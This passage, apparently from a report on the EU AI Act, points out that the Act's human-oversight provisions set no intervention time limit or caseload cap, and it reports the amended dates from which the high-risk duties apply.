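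None of these provisions sets a time limit for intervening or a maximum caseload. An organisation could appoint a well-trained overseer with a working stop button and still give that person more alerts than anyone could read. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that satisfies the duty to provide support.

An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
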